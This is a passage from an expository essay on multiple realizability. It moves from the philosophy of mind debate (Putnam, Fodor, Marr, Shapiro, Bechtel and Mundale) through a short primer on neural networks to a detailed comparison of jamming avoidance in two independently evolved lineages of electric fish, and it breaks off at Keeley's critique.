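# Multiple realizability: whether systems that do the same thing share internal structure, from electric fish to neural networks

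## What multiple realizability claims

Multiple realizability is the claim that systems built in different ways can carry out the same function. In the stock example, a mechanical watch keeps time with a spring, gears and hands, while a digital watch uses a quartz crystal, a chip that counts the crystal's vibrations, and a display. Both count as watches because of what they do. The structure or process that carries out a function in a particular system is called its realizer, so the gears and the chip are two realizers of timekeeping. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who are sceptical that minds are multiply realizable, introduce the idea with digital and analogue watches in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017).

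The claim entered philosophy in the 1960s as an argument about minds and brains. If pain or memory is like timekeeping, then a human, an octopus and a suitably programmed computer might all have it without sharing any relevant internal structure, and studying one might reveal little about how the others work. Biologists face the same problem when unrelated animals behave alike, as do researchers who study how artificial neural networks produce their answers.

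### Putnam's argument

In the 1950s a group of philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H2O. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that comparison requires a one-to-one match. All water is H2O and all H2O is water, so each kind of sensation would need its own kind of brain state, present exactly when the sensation is.

Hilary Putnam's reply first appeared in 1967 and was reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). Putnam argued that an identity theorist has to find a physical-chemical state for pain that the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in, since octopuses are molluscs and he had no doubt that they feel pain. No physically possible creature that isn't in pain could have a brain in that state. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain would have to share it, as a matter of natural law. Putnam granted that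 such a state might exist. Evolution produced nearly the same eye in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells, and perhaps it always produces the same physical basis for pain too. But he thought this an ambitious hypothesis, and the identity theorist needs a similar one for every other mental state. The theory would fail if even one mental state that octopuses and mammals share, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in each. An identity theorist could still call "the octopus state or the mammal state" a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed that move as ad hoc.

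In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* the argument takes this form:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. In 1969, David Lewis challenged the step from many realizers to no identity. "There is only one winning lottery number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict one another, but adding "per week", "this week" and "last week", respectively, removes the contradiction. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. This reply keeps an identity theory for each kind of nervous system but gives up the single theory for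 all of them that Putnam was attacking.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. He described an organism by a table that lists, for each internal state and each set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of each motor output. The table does not specify what the states are made of. He also argued that similar behavior in two systems is some reason to suspect a similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. He noted that one physical system can satisfy many such tables at once, so its functional organization is always relative to a chosen description.

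### Fodor and the special sciences

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from pain to every science other than basic physics. Suppose that economics or psychology has a law of the form S₁x → S₂x, meaning that anything in condition S₁ brings about condition S₂. On the account of reduction that Fodor attacked, a physicist who wants to reduce this law needs physical terms P₁ and P₂ and three further laws:

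S₁x ↔ P₁x

S₂x ↔ P₂x

P₁x → P₂x

The laws with double arrows are bridge laws, and each of them ties a term of the higher science to one physical kind.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good. A bridge law for it would need a physical description that fits all monetary exchanges and nothing else. But exchanges can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills, or a signature on a cheque. A physicist could at best offer a long list, "P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ", which would have to include every currency anyone could invent to count as a law. Fodor denied that such lists belong in laws. He accepted as laws that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes heat, but not that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. He concluded that economics does not reduce to physics, even though each payment is a physical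 event.

Fodor thought psychology relates to neurology as economics relates to physics. If different neural structures do the same psychological job "across times or across organisms", then neurology lacks the categories that psychology needs, and better microscopes would not supply them. This is the autonomy claim, that a science of functions can proceed independently of the science of the structures beneath it. Fodor offered little biological evidence that different structures do the same job. He wrote that there were no firm data for any but the grossest correspondence between types of psychological and neurological state, thought it "entirely possible" that nervous systems reach one end by many means, and otherwise relied on the prospect of computer simulation. Brian Keeley later used electric fish to dispute the inference to autonomy.

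Temperature is a textbook example of successful reduction, yet it is also multiply realized. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, it corresponds to a different quantity, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Jaegwon Kim and others concluded that reductions can be local, one for each kind of structure. If they are right, multiple realization only makes reduction piecemeal, which is a much weaker conclusion than Fodor wanted.

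### Actual cases, possible cases and change over time

Multiple realization occurs when systems whose relevant internal structure differs perform the same function, and multiple realizability is the possibility of this happening. If a silicon android could feel pain, pain would be multiply realizable even if nobody ever built such an android. For philosophers who hold that identities are necessary, that possibility is enough to refute an identity between pain and a brain state. The possibility alone is of little use to a physiologist, because whether recordings from a macaque's visual system are a guide to human vision depends on what macaques and humans are actually like. Animals and trained networks can provide direct evidence of multiple realization, but failing to find cases among them would not show that it is impossible.

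A single system can also realize the same function differently at different times. For example, a fixed volume of gas at a steady temperature passes through countless arrangements of molecules with the same mean energy. Development, changing task demands and injury can all shift a brain function from one set of structures to another. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a single human brain might have radically different ways of realizing the same mental state even at one moment, though he insisted that nobody yet knew whether it did.

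Recovery from brain injury is weaker evidence for multiple realizability than it looks. People who regain speech or movement usually perform worse than before, so it is unclear whether the new structure performs the old function or only a similar, poorer one. The same problem affects a much-discussed experiment from 2000, in which researchers redirected the visual input of ferrets to the auditory cortex and the animals could still see to some extent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics reply that the ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, so the function had changed. They add that the ferrets' auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the structures were less different than they first appeared.

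### Marr's three levels

Asking whether two systems are the same inside requires specifying a level of description. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished three levels. The top level is the task, meaning what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, and the way the system represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the physical parts that run the procedure.

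Marr's example was a cash register, whose task is addition. Addition suits shopping because the order in which a customer presents the goods should not change the bill, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The register can represent numbers in decimal or binary form. In decimal, it can add them column by column, carrying when a column exceeds nine. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure, though the child and the register are made of different parts. A second child might use a different procedure and add by counting upwards on her fingers.

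| System | Task | Algorithm | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash register | addition | columns, with carrying | wires and transistors |
| Child with a pencil | addition | columns, with carrying | a brain, a hand, paper |
| Child counting on fingers | addition | counting up one at a time | a brain, ten fingers |

The register and the child with a pencil do the same task with the same algorithm but are made of different parts. The two children are made of much the same kind of parts but use different algorithms. Whether addition is multiply realized here therefore depends on the level at which they are compared.

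The number of levels isn't fixed either. An earlier scheme by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four, with a separate level for how an algorithm is tied to particular mechanisms. They called the levels nearly independent. The levels are not fully independent because the available hardware affects which algorithms are practical. A brain has far more connections per cell than a conventional chip has per logic gate, which favours procedures that do many things at once. For an artificial network, the useful bottom level is the network's own parts, because the same network can run on many makes of chip and we learn little about how it works from that.

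### What makes a case genuine

Any two objects differ somehow, so if every difference counted, two watches off the same production line would be two realizations of timekeeping and the claim of multiple realizability would be trivial. In 2000 Shapiro proposed a stricter test, under which realizers must differ in properties that affect how they perform the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the test with his corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because colour doesn't help pull a cork. Less obviously, the same is true of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design, because both metals are rigid enough and their other chemical properties don't affect how the corkscrew works. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two geared arms would make a better pair, since their parts move the cork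 in different ways.

Polger and Shapiro later turned this into four conditions. Things of types A and B multiply realize a kind when one classification scheme groups them together, another separates them, the features that separate them are among those that make them count as the same kind, and the difference between A and B is distinct from the ordinary variation within that kind. Digital and analogue watches meet all four conditions. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different length do not, because watches ordinarily vary in that way. A watch and an hourglass also fail, because Polger and Shapiro think an hourglass is not enough like a watch to belong to the same kind.

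Shapiro also thought the test posed a dilemma for defenders of multiple realization. If two realizers share most of the properties that matter to the function, they are not different realizers. If they share few, hardly any laws will be true of both beyond what he called "numbingly dull" ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice, and there is little reason to treat them as one kind. Rosenberg (2001) objected that Shapiro had overlooked the source of multiple realization in nature, and argued that this source does produce causally relevant differences. Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro looks for the realizer's properties in the same object that has the function, while Fodor's side allows the properties of the parts to realize the properties of the whole. For example, steel and aluminium may be the same realizer of a corkscrew, but their atoms bond differently, so they could still be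 different realizers of rigidity. Whether the shared laws are dull depends on the case, since two mechanisms that agree in a detailed pattern of responses, condition by condition, have much more in common worth stating than two that agree only in catching mice.

Whether two systems differ can also depend on how coarsely they are described. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, call this coarseness grain, and they suspect that philosophers have been using two grains at once. Hunger is the same in humans and octopuses if it is described coarsely, as a state that leads to food-seeking, but their brains differ when described finely, down to cells and chemistry. Multiple realization appears when the coarse description of the mind is paired with the fine description of the brain. Bechtel and Mundale argue that it mostly disappears when mind and brain are described at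 the same grain. At a fine grain, an octopus's hunger also differs from a human's, in which foods the animal seeks and how and when it seeks them. At a coarse grain, many brains look alike, and neuroscientists treat them as alike. Korbinian Brodmann, whose early twentieth-century map of the cortex is still in use, compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species.

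How alike two eyes seem depends on how finely they are described. Putnam cited the eyes of octopuses and mammals as virtually identical physical structures. In 2004, Mark Couch listed differences between octopus and primate eyes in their visual pigments, their retinas, how they focus light, the stimuli they respond to and their reaction times. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Couch's is more detailed, and at that level of detail the eyes differ in function as well as structure.

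Keeping the grain constant is difficult. Vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision can be ranked from coarse to fine, but, as the Brains Blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* notes, there is no obvious matching scale for brain cells and their parts. Bechtel and Mundale partly answer this by arguing that sameness is always relative to a purpose, so an investigator should fix the purpose before making the comparison. Their choice of evidence drew a separate objection. Mammals have similar brain areas largely because they inherited them from common ancestors, so the similarity provides little evidence about whether a different structure could have performed the same function. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to their work, argues that the relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved independently. Electric fish provide such evidence, since two lineages separately evolved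 the same way of avoiding interference from a neighbour's signals.

### How alike the behaviour has to be

"Behaves the same" can mean at least three things. The weakest sense is an equal score on a test. Two pupils can each get 80 sums right out of 100 and miss entirely different ones.

A stronger standard requires the same output for every input in a stated range. For example, two systems that add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 can be tested on all 10,000 pairs. If they agree on every pair, they have the same input-output function over that range, but they can still differ inside. One might look up each answer in a stored table while the other adds in columns. They may disagree outside the range, since the table has no entry for 100 plus 1.

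The most demanding standard also requires the systems to respond in the same way to damage or altered conditions. Erasing one entry from the table makes one sum wrong, while disabling the carry from the units column to the tens makes 4,500 of the 10,000 sums ten too low. Testing intact systems near the limits of their performance can be just as informative, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways there. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for matching the two eyes' images as an account of human stereo vision, mainly because of experiments on what people see. Comparing damage brings back the problem of grain, however, since someone has to decide what counts as the same damage to a table and to a carrying procedure.

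### Artificial networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit holds a number, its activation, computed from the numbers in the previous layer. The unit multiplies each incoming number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The activation is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where n is the number of incoming numbers.

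Engineers set a network's weights by training it, starting from random values. The network processes some examples, and a program measures the error in its outputs, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes those changes. The process repeats many thousands of times. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights end with different weights, often with nearly equal performance. This makes networks convenient for studying multiple realization. Researchers can't rerun the evolution of a fish, but they can train the same network design again from a new random start and read every weight.

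Language models predict the next piece of a text, and most use a design called the transformer. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates these lists. Attention heads do some of this updating. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. For instance, a head that gives nearly all its weight to the previous token passes information one step along the text. Researchers may study a head, a unit, or a direction in activation space, which is a particular pattern of activity across many units. Each of these is called a component, and a set of connected components that together carry out a function is called a circuit.

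Researchers usually find out what a component contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and running the network again. The equivalent in animals is a lesion. If performance drops, the network needed that component under those conditions, but it does not follow that the component carries out the function. A digital watch, for example, stops when someone takes out the battery, even though the battery does not count the seconds. Bechtel and Mundale give the same warning about brain damage.

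## How two lineages of electric fish avoid jamming each other

Weakly electric fish sense nearby objects by generating an electric field and detecting how the objects distort it, an ability called electrolocation. An electric organ, which in most species consists of modified muscle cells, drives current out into the water and back through the skin, which is covered in receptors that detect the distortion. The fish can distinguish objects that only resist current, which change the strength of the signal at the skin, from objects that store charge, which also delay the signal by some microseconds.

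*Gymnarchus niloticus* lives in Africa and the genus *Eigenmannia* in South America. Both discharge continuously in a nearly pure wave, and each individual keeps to its own frequency, between 250 and 600 cycles per second (Hz). When two fish with similar frequencies meet, their combined wave alternately grows and fades. This beat has a frequency equal to the difference between the two fish's frequencies. Petzold, Alves-Gomes and Smith explain in *Chirping and asymmetric jamming avoidance responses in the electric fish Distocyclus conirostris* that beats slower than about 10 Hz can mask the small distortions that objects cause in a fish's electric field.

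When two fish with similar frequencies meet, they shift their frequencies apart, which is called the jamming avoidance response. *Evolution of Time-Coding Systems in Weakly Electric Fishes* (Kawasaki, 2009) gives the example of a 400 Hz fish that meets a 398 Hz fish. The first raises its frequency to about 405 Hz and the second lowers its frequency to about 393 Hz, so the beat speeds up from 2 Hz to 12 Hz. The interference continues, but later stages of the brain largely filter out changes that fast. To shift in the right direction, each fish has to detect whether its neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own.

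### Two separate origins

Lampreys, sharks and sturgeons have an electric sense that picks up weak, slow signals from prey. The common ancestor of most modern bony fishes lost it. According to Kawasaki, it reappeared separately in two groups, one including the African electric fish and the other the South American ones. Catfish, the closest relatives of the South American electric fish, have receptors for slow signals. So does *Xenomystus*, a close relative of the African ones, which has no electric organ. In each lineage, then, the sense for slow signals probably came before the electric organ and the new type of receptor tuned to the fish's own discharge.

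*Comparable Ages for the Independent Origins of Electrogenesis* traces the two lineages to dissimilar ancestors that produced no electric discharge, and Caputi, in *Living life with an electric touch*, also treats the African and American discharges as separate developments. The jamming avoidance response seems to have evolved after the electric organ. *Sternopygus*, from an early branch of the South American wave-type fish, lacks it, and *Gymnarchus* is the only African species that discharges in a continuous wave.

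Although the two lineages evolved jamming avoidance independently, both inherited a vertebrate brain with the same main divisions and many of the same kinds of neuron. Similarities between their circuits could therefore reflect this shared inheritance as well as the demands of the task.

### What the combined signal contains

Suppose a fish discharges at 400 Hz, and its own signal has an amplitude of 1 at some patch of skin. A neighbour's 404 Hz signal reaches the same patch with an amplitude of 0.2. The receptors there receive the sum:

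s(t) = sin(2π·400t) + 0.2 sin(2π·404t)

The neighbour's wave gains four cycles per second on the fish's own, so the two line up every 250 milliseconds. Their peaks then add, and the amplitude is 1.2. Half a beat (125 milliseconds) later, the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other, and the amplitude is 0.8.

The neighbour also shifts the timing of the combined wave. Let θ = 2π·4t be the angle by which the neighbour's wave has moved ahead since the two last lined up. The combined wave then has amplitude A and runs ahead of the fish's own wave by an angle φ, where

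A = √(1 + 0.2² + 2·0.2·cos θ)

tan φ = 0.2 sin θ / (1 + 0.2 cos θ)

The largest value of φ is the angle whose sine is 0.2, about 11.5 degrees. One cycle at 400 Hz lasts 2,500 microseconds, so the combined wave runs early by up to 2,500 × 11.5/360, or about 80 microseconds. In the other half of the beat, it runs late by up to the same amount.

If the neighbour is at 396 Hz instead, its wave falls behind and θ becomes negative. Changing the sign of θ leaves cos θ unchanged, so the amplitude rises and falls exactly as before. But sin θ changes sign, so timing shifts that were early are now late, and vice versa.

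| Time since the waves lined up | Amplitude | Timing with a 404 Hz neighbour | Timing with a 396 Hz neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.20, at its peak | no shift | no shift |
| 62.5 ms | 1.02, falling | 79 μs early | 79 μs late |
| 125 ms | 0.80, at its lowest | no shift | no shift |
| 187.5 ms | 1.02, rising | 79 μs late | 79 μs early |

The amplitude column is the same for both neighbours, so amplitude alone cannot distinguish them. Timing alone is almost as uninformative. In both cases the wave swings between early and late four times per second, and without the amplitude there is nothing to mark where a beat begins. (The swing is slightly lopsided. With the higher neighbour, it takes 109 milliseconds to go from earliest to latest and 141 to return, and with the lower neighbour these durations change places. The difference shrinks as the neighbour's signal gets weaker.)

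The order in which amplitude and timing change shows whether the neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than the fish's own. With a higher-frequency neighbour, the combined wave runs early while it fades and late while it grows. With a lower-frequency neighbour, the timing is reversed. On a graph of amplitude against timing, each beat therefore traces a loop whose direction depends on which fish has the higher frequency.

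### Four rules that both fish follow

Walter Heiligenberg and his colleagues worked out how *Eigenmannia* uses this information through experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1993 Masashi Kawasaki tested *Gymnarchus* and found that it uses the same procedure. *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response* (Kawasaki, 1996) describes the procedure as four features that the two fish share.

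The fish do not use their own pacemaker nucleus to tell whether a neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than theirs, though comparing the two would be the simplest method. The pacemaker nucleus is a cluster of hindbrain neurons that fire in synchrony and trigger each discharge. To test whether the fish make this comparison, experimenters silenced the electric organ with curare, a drug that blocks signals from nerves to muscles. The pacemaker kept running, but the fish no longer produced a field. The experimenters then applied one artificial signal in place of the fish's own discharge and another in place of a neighbour's.

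Suppose the pacemaker is running at 400 Hz, the replacement signal is at 410 Hz and the artificial neighbour is at 406 Hz. A fish that compared the neighbour with its pacemaker would find it 6 Hz higher and so lower its own frequency, while a fish that relied on the signals at its skin would find it 4 Hz lower and so raise its own frequency. Heiligenberg, Baker and Matsubara (1978), in *The Jamming Avoidance Response in Eigenmannia revisited*, used this method on *Eigenmannia*, and Kawasaki used it on *Gymnarchus*. In both fish, the response followed the difference between the two external signals, regardless of the pacemaker's frequency.

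**They combine amplitude with timing.** In behavioural experiments, both species used the order of amplitude and timing changes to choose whether to raise or lower their discharge frequency. Kawasaki gives thresholds of about 0.02% for amplitude and 100 to 300 nanoseconds for timing in both fish. The changes in the worked example, 20% in amplitude and 80 microseconds in timing, are hundreds of times larger than these thresholds.

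A fish that relies on the beat should respond mistakenly to a signal at a very different frequency if it produces a similar beat. *Beat encoding at mistuned octaves within single electrosensory neurons* reports a test of this prediction on five fish. Each fish was played signals 5 Hz below its own frequency and 5 Hz below two, three, four and five times that frequency. All five fish raised their frequency in response to the first three signals. A fish at 400 Hz would therefore raise its frequency in response to a signal at 795 Hz, even though a signal so far above its own would not ordinarily risk jamming it. The result fits a procedure that uses the beat without measuring the neighbour's frequency directly.

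**They measure timing by comparing parts of the body.** A wave can only be early or late relative to something else, and since the first rule excludes the pacemaker as the reference, the fish use another patch of skin. A fish's own electric organ is inside its body and stimulates the skin fairly evenly. A neighbour's current arrives from outside in roughly parallel lines, so it enters some patches head-on and runs along the surface of others. If the neighbour's signal has an amplitude of 0.2 at patch A and 0.05 at patch B, the timing shifts by up to 80 microseconds at A but only up to 20 at B, and the fish can detect the difference. When experimenters removed these differences between patches, the jamming avoidance response disappeared in both species.

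**They pool results from the whole body.** Comparing two patches gives an ambiguous answer because the neighbour's current also reaches the reference patch. With the neighbour at 404 Hz, halfway through the fading part of the beat, the wave is 79 microseconds early at A and 20 microseconds early at B. Measured against B, the wave at A is 59 microseconds early while fading, which correctly indicates that the neighbour's frequency is higher, but measuring B against A makes the wave 59 microseconds late and wrongly indicates a lower frequency. If the neighbour turns so that B receives more of its current than A, measuring B against A gives the correct answer instead.

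The fish solve this problem by giving more weight to patches where the amplitude changes more. In the example, the amplitude varies by 0.2 either side of its average at A and by 0.05 at B. If weight is proportional to that variation, the correct answer from A counts four times as much as the wrong one from B. *The control of Eigenmannia's pacemaker by distributed evaluation of electroreceptive afferences* (Heiligenberg and Bastian, 1980) analysed this pooling in *Eigenmannia*, and Kawasaki found it in *Gymnarchus*. Heiligenberg and his colleagues called it a "neuronal democracy". Both fish shift in the correct direction however the neighbour's field is oriented.

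The two lineages share all four rules, which is a much more specific match than reaching the same outcome. A fish could also avoid jamming by comparing its neighbour's signal with that of its own pacemaker, which looks simpler. The shared procedure may work better than the alternatives, or both lineages may already have had most of the machinery for it, since electrolocation also requires a fish to detect small changes in amplitude and timing and compare them across its body.

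Kawasaki favours the explanation that the fish evolved their extreme sensitivity for electrolocation. Near the threshold, the jamming avoidance response is so small and slow that it would hardly reduce jamming. But a fish's field weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting a distant object requires very high sensitivity. If this is right, the two lineages arrived at the same procedure independently, but both started with similar sensory systems that had evolved for electrolocation.

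### Where each fish compares timing

The two fish follow the same rules but do not carry out every step in the same part of the brain. *Gymnarchus* makes the timing comparison in the electrosensory lateral line lobe of the hindbrain, while *Eigenmannia* makes it further along the pathway, in the torus semicircularis of the midbrain.

Both pathways begin with receptors whose nerve fibres fire one impulse per cycle of the wave, so the impulses preserve the signal's timing. In *Gymnarchus*, each of these fibres splits on entering the hindbrain. One branch goes straight to an ovoidal cell, the neuron that apparently compares times. The other goes to a giant cell, which fires once per cycle and passes the signal to ovoidal cells elsewhere in the lobe. Each ovoidal cell has only two inputs, one directly from a receptor fibre and one through a giant cell from a different part of the skin. The giant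 cell's terminal covers about 85% of the ovoidal cell's body, and the direct fibre covers nearly all of its single dendrite, a branch that receives signals.

In *Eigenmannia*, the fibres from the receptors end on spherical cells in the hindbrain, which pass the timing along to the midbrain without comparing it. There, some branches of the spherical cells' axons go directly to small cells, and others go to giant cells that connect to small cells. Each small cell receives input from one giant cell and several spherical cells, and compares the timing of their signals. In *Phase and amplitude computations in the midbrain of an electric fish*, Heiligenberg and Rose (1985) recorded from inside neurons in this part of the brain and found that the small cells changed their firing rate with the difference in timing.

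Kawasaki and Guo (1996), in *Neuronal circuitry for comparison of timing in the electrosensory lateral line lobe*, identified the hindbrain circuit in *Gymnarchus*. In the experiment Kawasaki describes, they put a fish in a chamber that electrically isolated its head from its trunk. When they shifted the timing at the head by 70 microseconds and kept the trunk steady, a neuron fired more as the head signal moved ahead. When they shifted the trunk instead and kept the head steady, it fired more as the trunk signal fell behind. Shifting both together had little effect, which showed that the neuron was responding to the difference in timing between head and trunk.

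Despite their different locations, the circuits have very similar layouts. In both, timing signals reach the comparing cells by a direct and an indirect route. The indirect route runs through giant cells that have wide-spreading axons and no dendrites. The comparing cells in both circuits sit in layered tissue. Thick axons carry the impulses quickly, which helps preserve their timing. Both circuits also use synapses that combine electrical and chemical transmission.

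*Eigenmannia* and *Gymnarchus* differ in where neurons sensitive to very small timing differences appear in the brain. In *Neuronal Sensitivity to Microsecond Time Disparities in the Electrosensory System*, Matsushita and Kawasaki tested 123 units, each apparently a single neuron, in the hindbrain of *Gymnarchus*. About 60% responded to a timing shift of 5 microseconds and 18% to a shift of 1 microsecond. In *Eigenmannia*, researchers had found neurons about as sensitive as the whole fish only in the diencephalon, a region beyond the midbrain at the end of the sensory pathway. This suggests that *Eigenmannia* gains much of its precision by pooling signals over several later stages, while some individual neurons in *Gymnarchus* are already very precise at an early stage.

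Separate neurons respond to changes in amplitude and in timing, and neither set can tell whether a neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than the fish's own. In both fish, their signals converge in the torus semicircularis, after the timing comparison. *Nonlinear response properties of combination-sensitive electrosensory neurons in the midbrain* (Carlson and Kawasaki, 2004) reports recordings from *Gymnarchus* neurons there that respond to particular combinations of amplitude and timing. Many are selective for the sign of the frequency difference.

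Later recordings from inside these neurons showed that their selectivity arises because amplitude and timing signals reach them with different delays. The two signals arrive together and reinforce each other only when the events occur in one order. The neuron's membrane amplifies the combined signal, which sharpens the neuron's preference for that order. Kawasaki reports similar mechanisms in *Eigenmannia*, although sign-selective neurons are scarcer in its midbrain.

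| What is compared | *Gymnarchus* | *Eigenmannia* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | move away from the neighbour's frequency | the same |
| Algorithm | four rules | the same four |
| Region where timing is compared | hindbrain | midbrain |
| Inputs to each comparing cell | one direct, one through a giant cell | several direct, one through a giant cell |
| Region where amplitude and timing meet | midbrain | midbrain |
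| Midbrain neurons selective for the sign | abundant | relatively scarce |

As far as the experiments tested, the two fish perform the same task with the same algorithm, but some of their parts differ. Whether this is multiple realization depends on which differences matter. Moving a timing circuit from one brain region to another may not change how it compares times, just as moving the carrying mechanism inside a cash register would not change how it adds. Differences in the number of inputs to each comparing cell and in the stages at which precision builds up are more likely to matter, because they could affect how the comparison works. Brian Keeley used this pair of fish to argue that comparing behaviour and comparing brains should be done together.

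### Relatives with similar parts and different behaviour

*Apteronotus*, another South American genus, is closely related to *Eigenmannia* and also has a jamming avoidance response, but it only ever raises its frequency. Petzold and colleagues link this to differences in the circuits that control the response. In *Eigenmannia*, two small clusters of neurons, called nuclei, adjust the pacemaker. The prepacemaker nucleus is normally quiet, and activating it raises the frequency. The sublemniscal prepacemaker nucleus is normally active, and inhibiting it lowers the frequency. *Apteronotus* raises its frequency through the sublemniscal nucleus, which *Eigenmannia* uses to lower its own.

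This structural difference between *Eigenmannia* and *Apteronotus* is clearer than the one between *Gymnarchus* and *Eigenmannia*, even though *Eigenmannia* and *Apteronotus* are more closely related. Destroying the sublemniscal nucleus stops *Eigenmannia* from lowering its frequency in response to a neighbour. Judging from the anatomy, the same lesion should stop *Apteronotus* from raising its frequency. However, the two fish behave alike only when they shift their frequency upward, so their full responses are not equivalent.

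*Sternopygus*, by contrast, has much of the sensory machinery for avoiding jamming but does not shift its frequency when another fish approaches. It has receptors for amplitude and timing like those of its relatives, and its brain contains neurons that are selective for whether a neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own.

Gary Rose and John Canfield showed in 1991 that *Sternopygus* can use the sign of the frequency difference, meaning whether another signal is above or below its own frequency. These fish naturally follow the movements of a tube they are hiding in. Before each movement of the tube, Rose and Canfield played a signal slightly above or below the fish's own frequency. After training, the fish swam forwards or backwards in response to the signal alone. *Sternopygus* seems to lack a connection between detecting the sign and controlling its discharge. In *Eigenmannia*,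 a chemical that excites neurons raises or lowers the discharge frequency when applied to different parts of a brain region called the nucleus electrosensorius. In *Sternopygus*, the chemical had no visible effect on the frequency.

*Sternopygus* may have little need for a jamming avoidance response. Petzold and colleagues note that it is largely solitary and that signals of realistic strength from other fish hardly impair its electrolocation. Kawasaki thinks its sign-selective neurons must serve electrolocation, and regards them as a precursor of the response in later species. A researcher who found these neurons without watching the fish could easily conclude, wrongly, that it avoids jamming.

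The African fish *Gnathonemus* is a relative of *Gymnarchus*, but it emits short pulses instead of a continuous wave. Each time its brain commands a discharge, it also sends a copy of the command, called a corollary discharge, to its sensory areas. The copy lets the fish distinguish signals caused by its own discharges from those caused by its neighbours. *Gymnarchus* has a similarly organized pacemaker nucleus, but the corresponding pathway never reaches a sensory area. Kawasaki found the absence surprising because a close relative has this kind of internal reference.

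*Gymnarchus* may once have had such a reference. Its pacemaker signals pass through a pair of relay nuclei that *Eigenmannia* lacks and that now seem to have no purpose. In *Gnathonemus*, a similar pair distributes the copy of the command to other brain areas. Kawasaki therefore suggests that *Gymnarchus* lost the copying function but kept some of the anatomy, though he thinks researchers need to study more species to be sure.

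The location of the timing comparison does not depend on how closely the fish are related either. *Gnathonemus* and *Brienomyrus*, another African pulse-type fish, compare timing in the midbrain, as the distantly related *Eigenmannia* does, while their close relative *Gymnarchus* uses the hindbrain. In *Brienomyrus*, the comparison serves a different purpose. It measures the length of another fish's pulse, which reveals that fish's species and sex. Yet the circuit has the same direct and indirect routes as those in *Gymnarchus* and *Eigenmannia*. So a similar layout can serve different behaviours, and corresponding brain structures can have different functions even in close relatives.

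### How secure the match is

*Resolving competing theories for control of the jamming avoidance response* (Takizawa, Rose and Kawasaki, 1999) describes a debate of more than two decades between two theories of the algorithm *Eigenmannia* uses to find the right direction. The study examines the role of amplitude changes when the fish lowers its frequency, which bears on the second rule. The lopsided timing in the worked example shows that a fish could in principle use timing alone, but researchers have found neurons in both fish that respond to specific combinations of amplitude and timing, which is evidence against this. If *Eigenmannia* did turn out to rely on timing alone, the two species would share a behaviour without sharing the whole algorithm.

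The behaviour also varies with sex and age more than the standard description suggests. Kramer (1987), in *The Sexually Dimorphic Jamming Avoidance Response in the Electric Fish Eigenmannia*, tested three adult females carrying eggs. They lowered their frequency by at least 3 Hz when the signal's frequency was higher than their own, but responded weakly or not at all when it was lower. Juveniles responded more strongly in both directions, and males did not reliably respond.

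Petzold and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in four wild *Distocyclus conirostris*, a close relative of *Eigenmannia*. The fish consistently lowered their frequency when the signal was higher than their own. In 20 trials with a lower signal, they raised their frequency in 8 and lowered it in 12, which brought them closer to the signal. They also responded to signals 20 and 40 Hz above their own, well outside the range that normally impairs electrolocation. Petzold and colleagues suggest that the response may have a social function as well as reducing interference, perhaps helping the fish avoid aggression or maintain a hierarchy.

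These results do not undermine the anatomical comparisons, but they make the shared task harder to define. The evidence that *Gymnarchus* and *Eigenmannia* perform the same task is strongest when the task is defined as shifting their own frequency away from a signal a few hertz above or below it. Experiments on that task do not establish that both species use the response for the same social purposes, or that every *Eigenmannia* performs it equally well.

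## Keeley's critique and the replies to it

In *Shocking Lessons from Electric Fish*, Brian Keeley (2000) attributes to Fodor the argument that psychology is theoretically independent of neurobiology because different structures carry out the same psychological functions. Keeley accepts that psychological functions are multiply realized but denies that psychology's autonomy follows from this.

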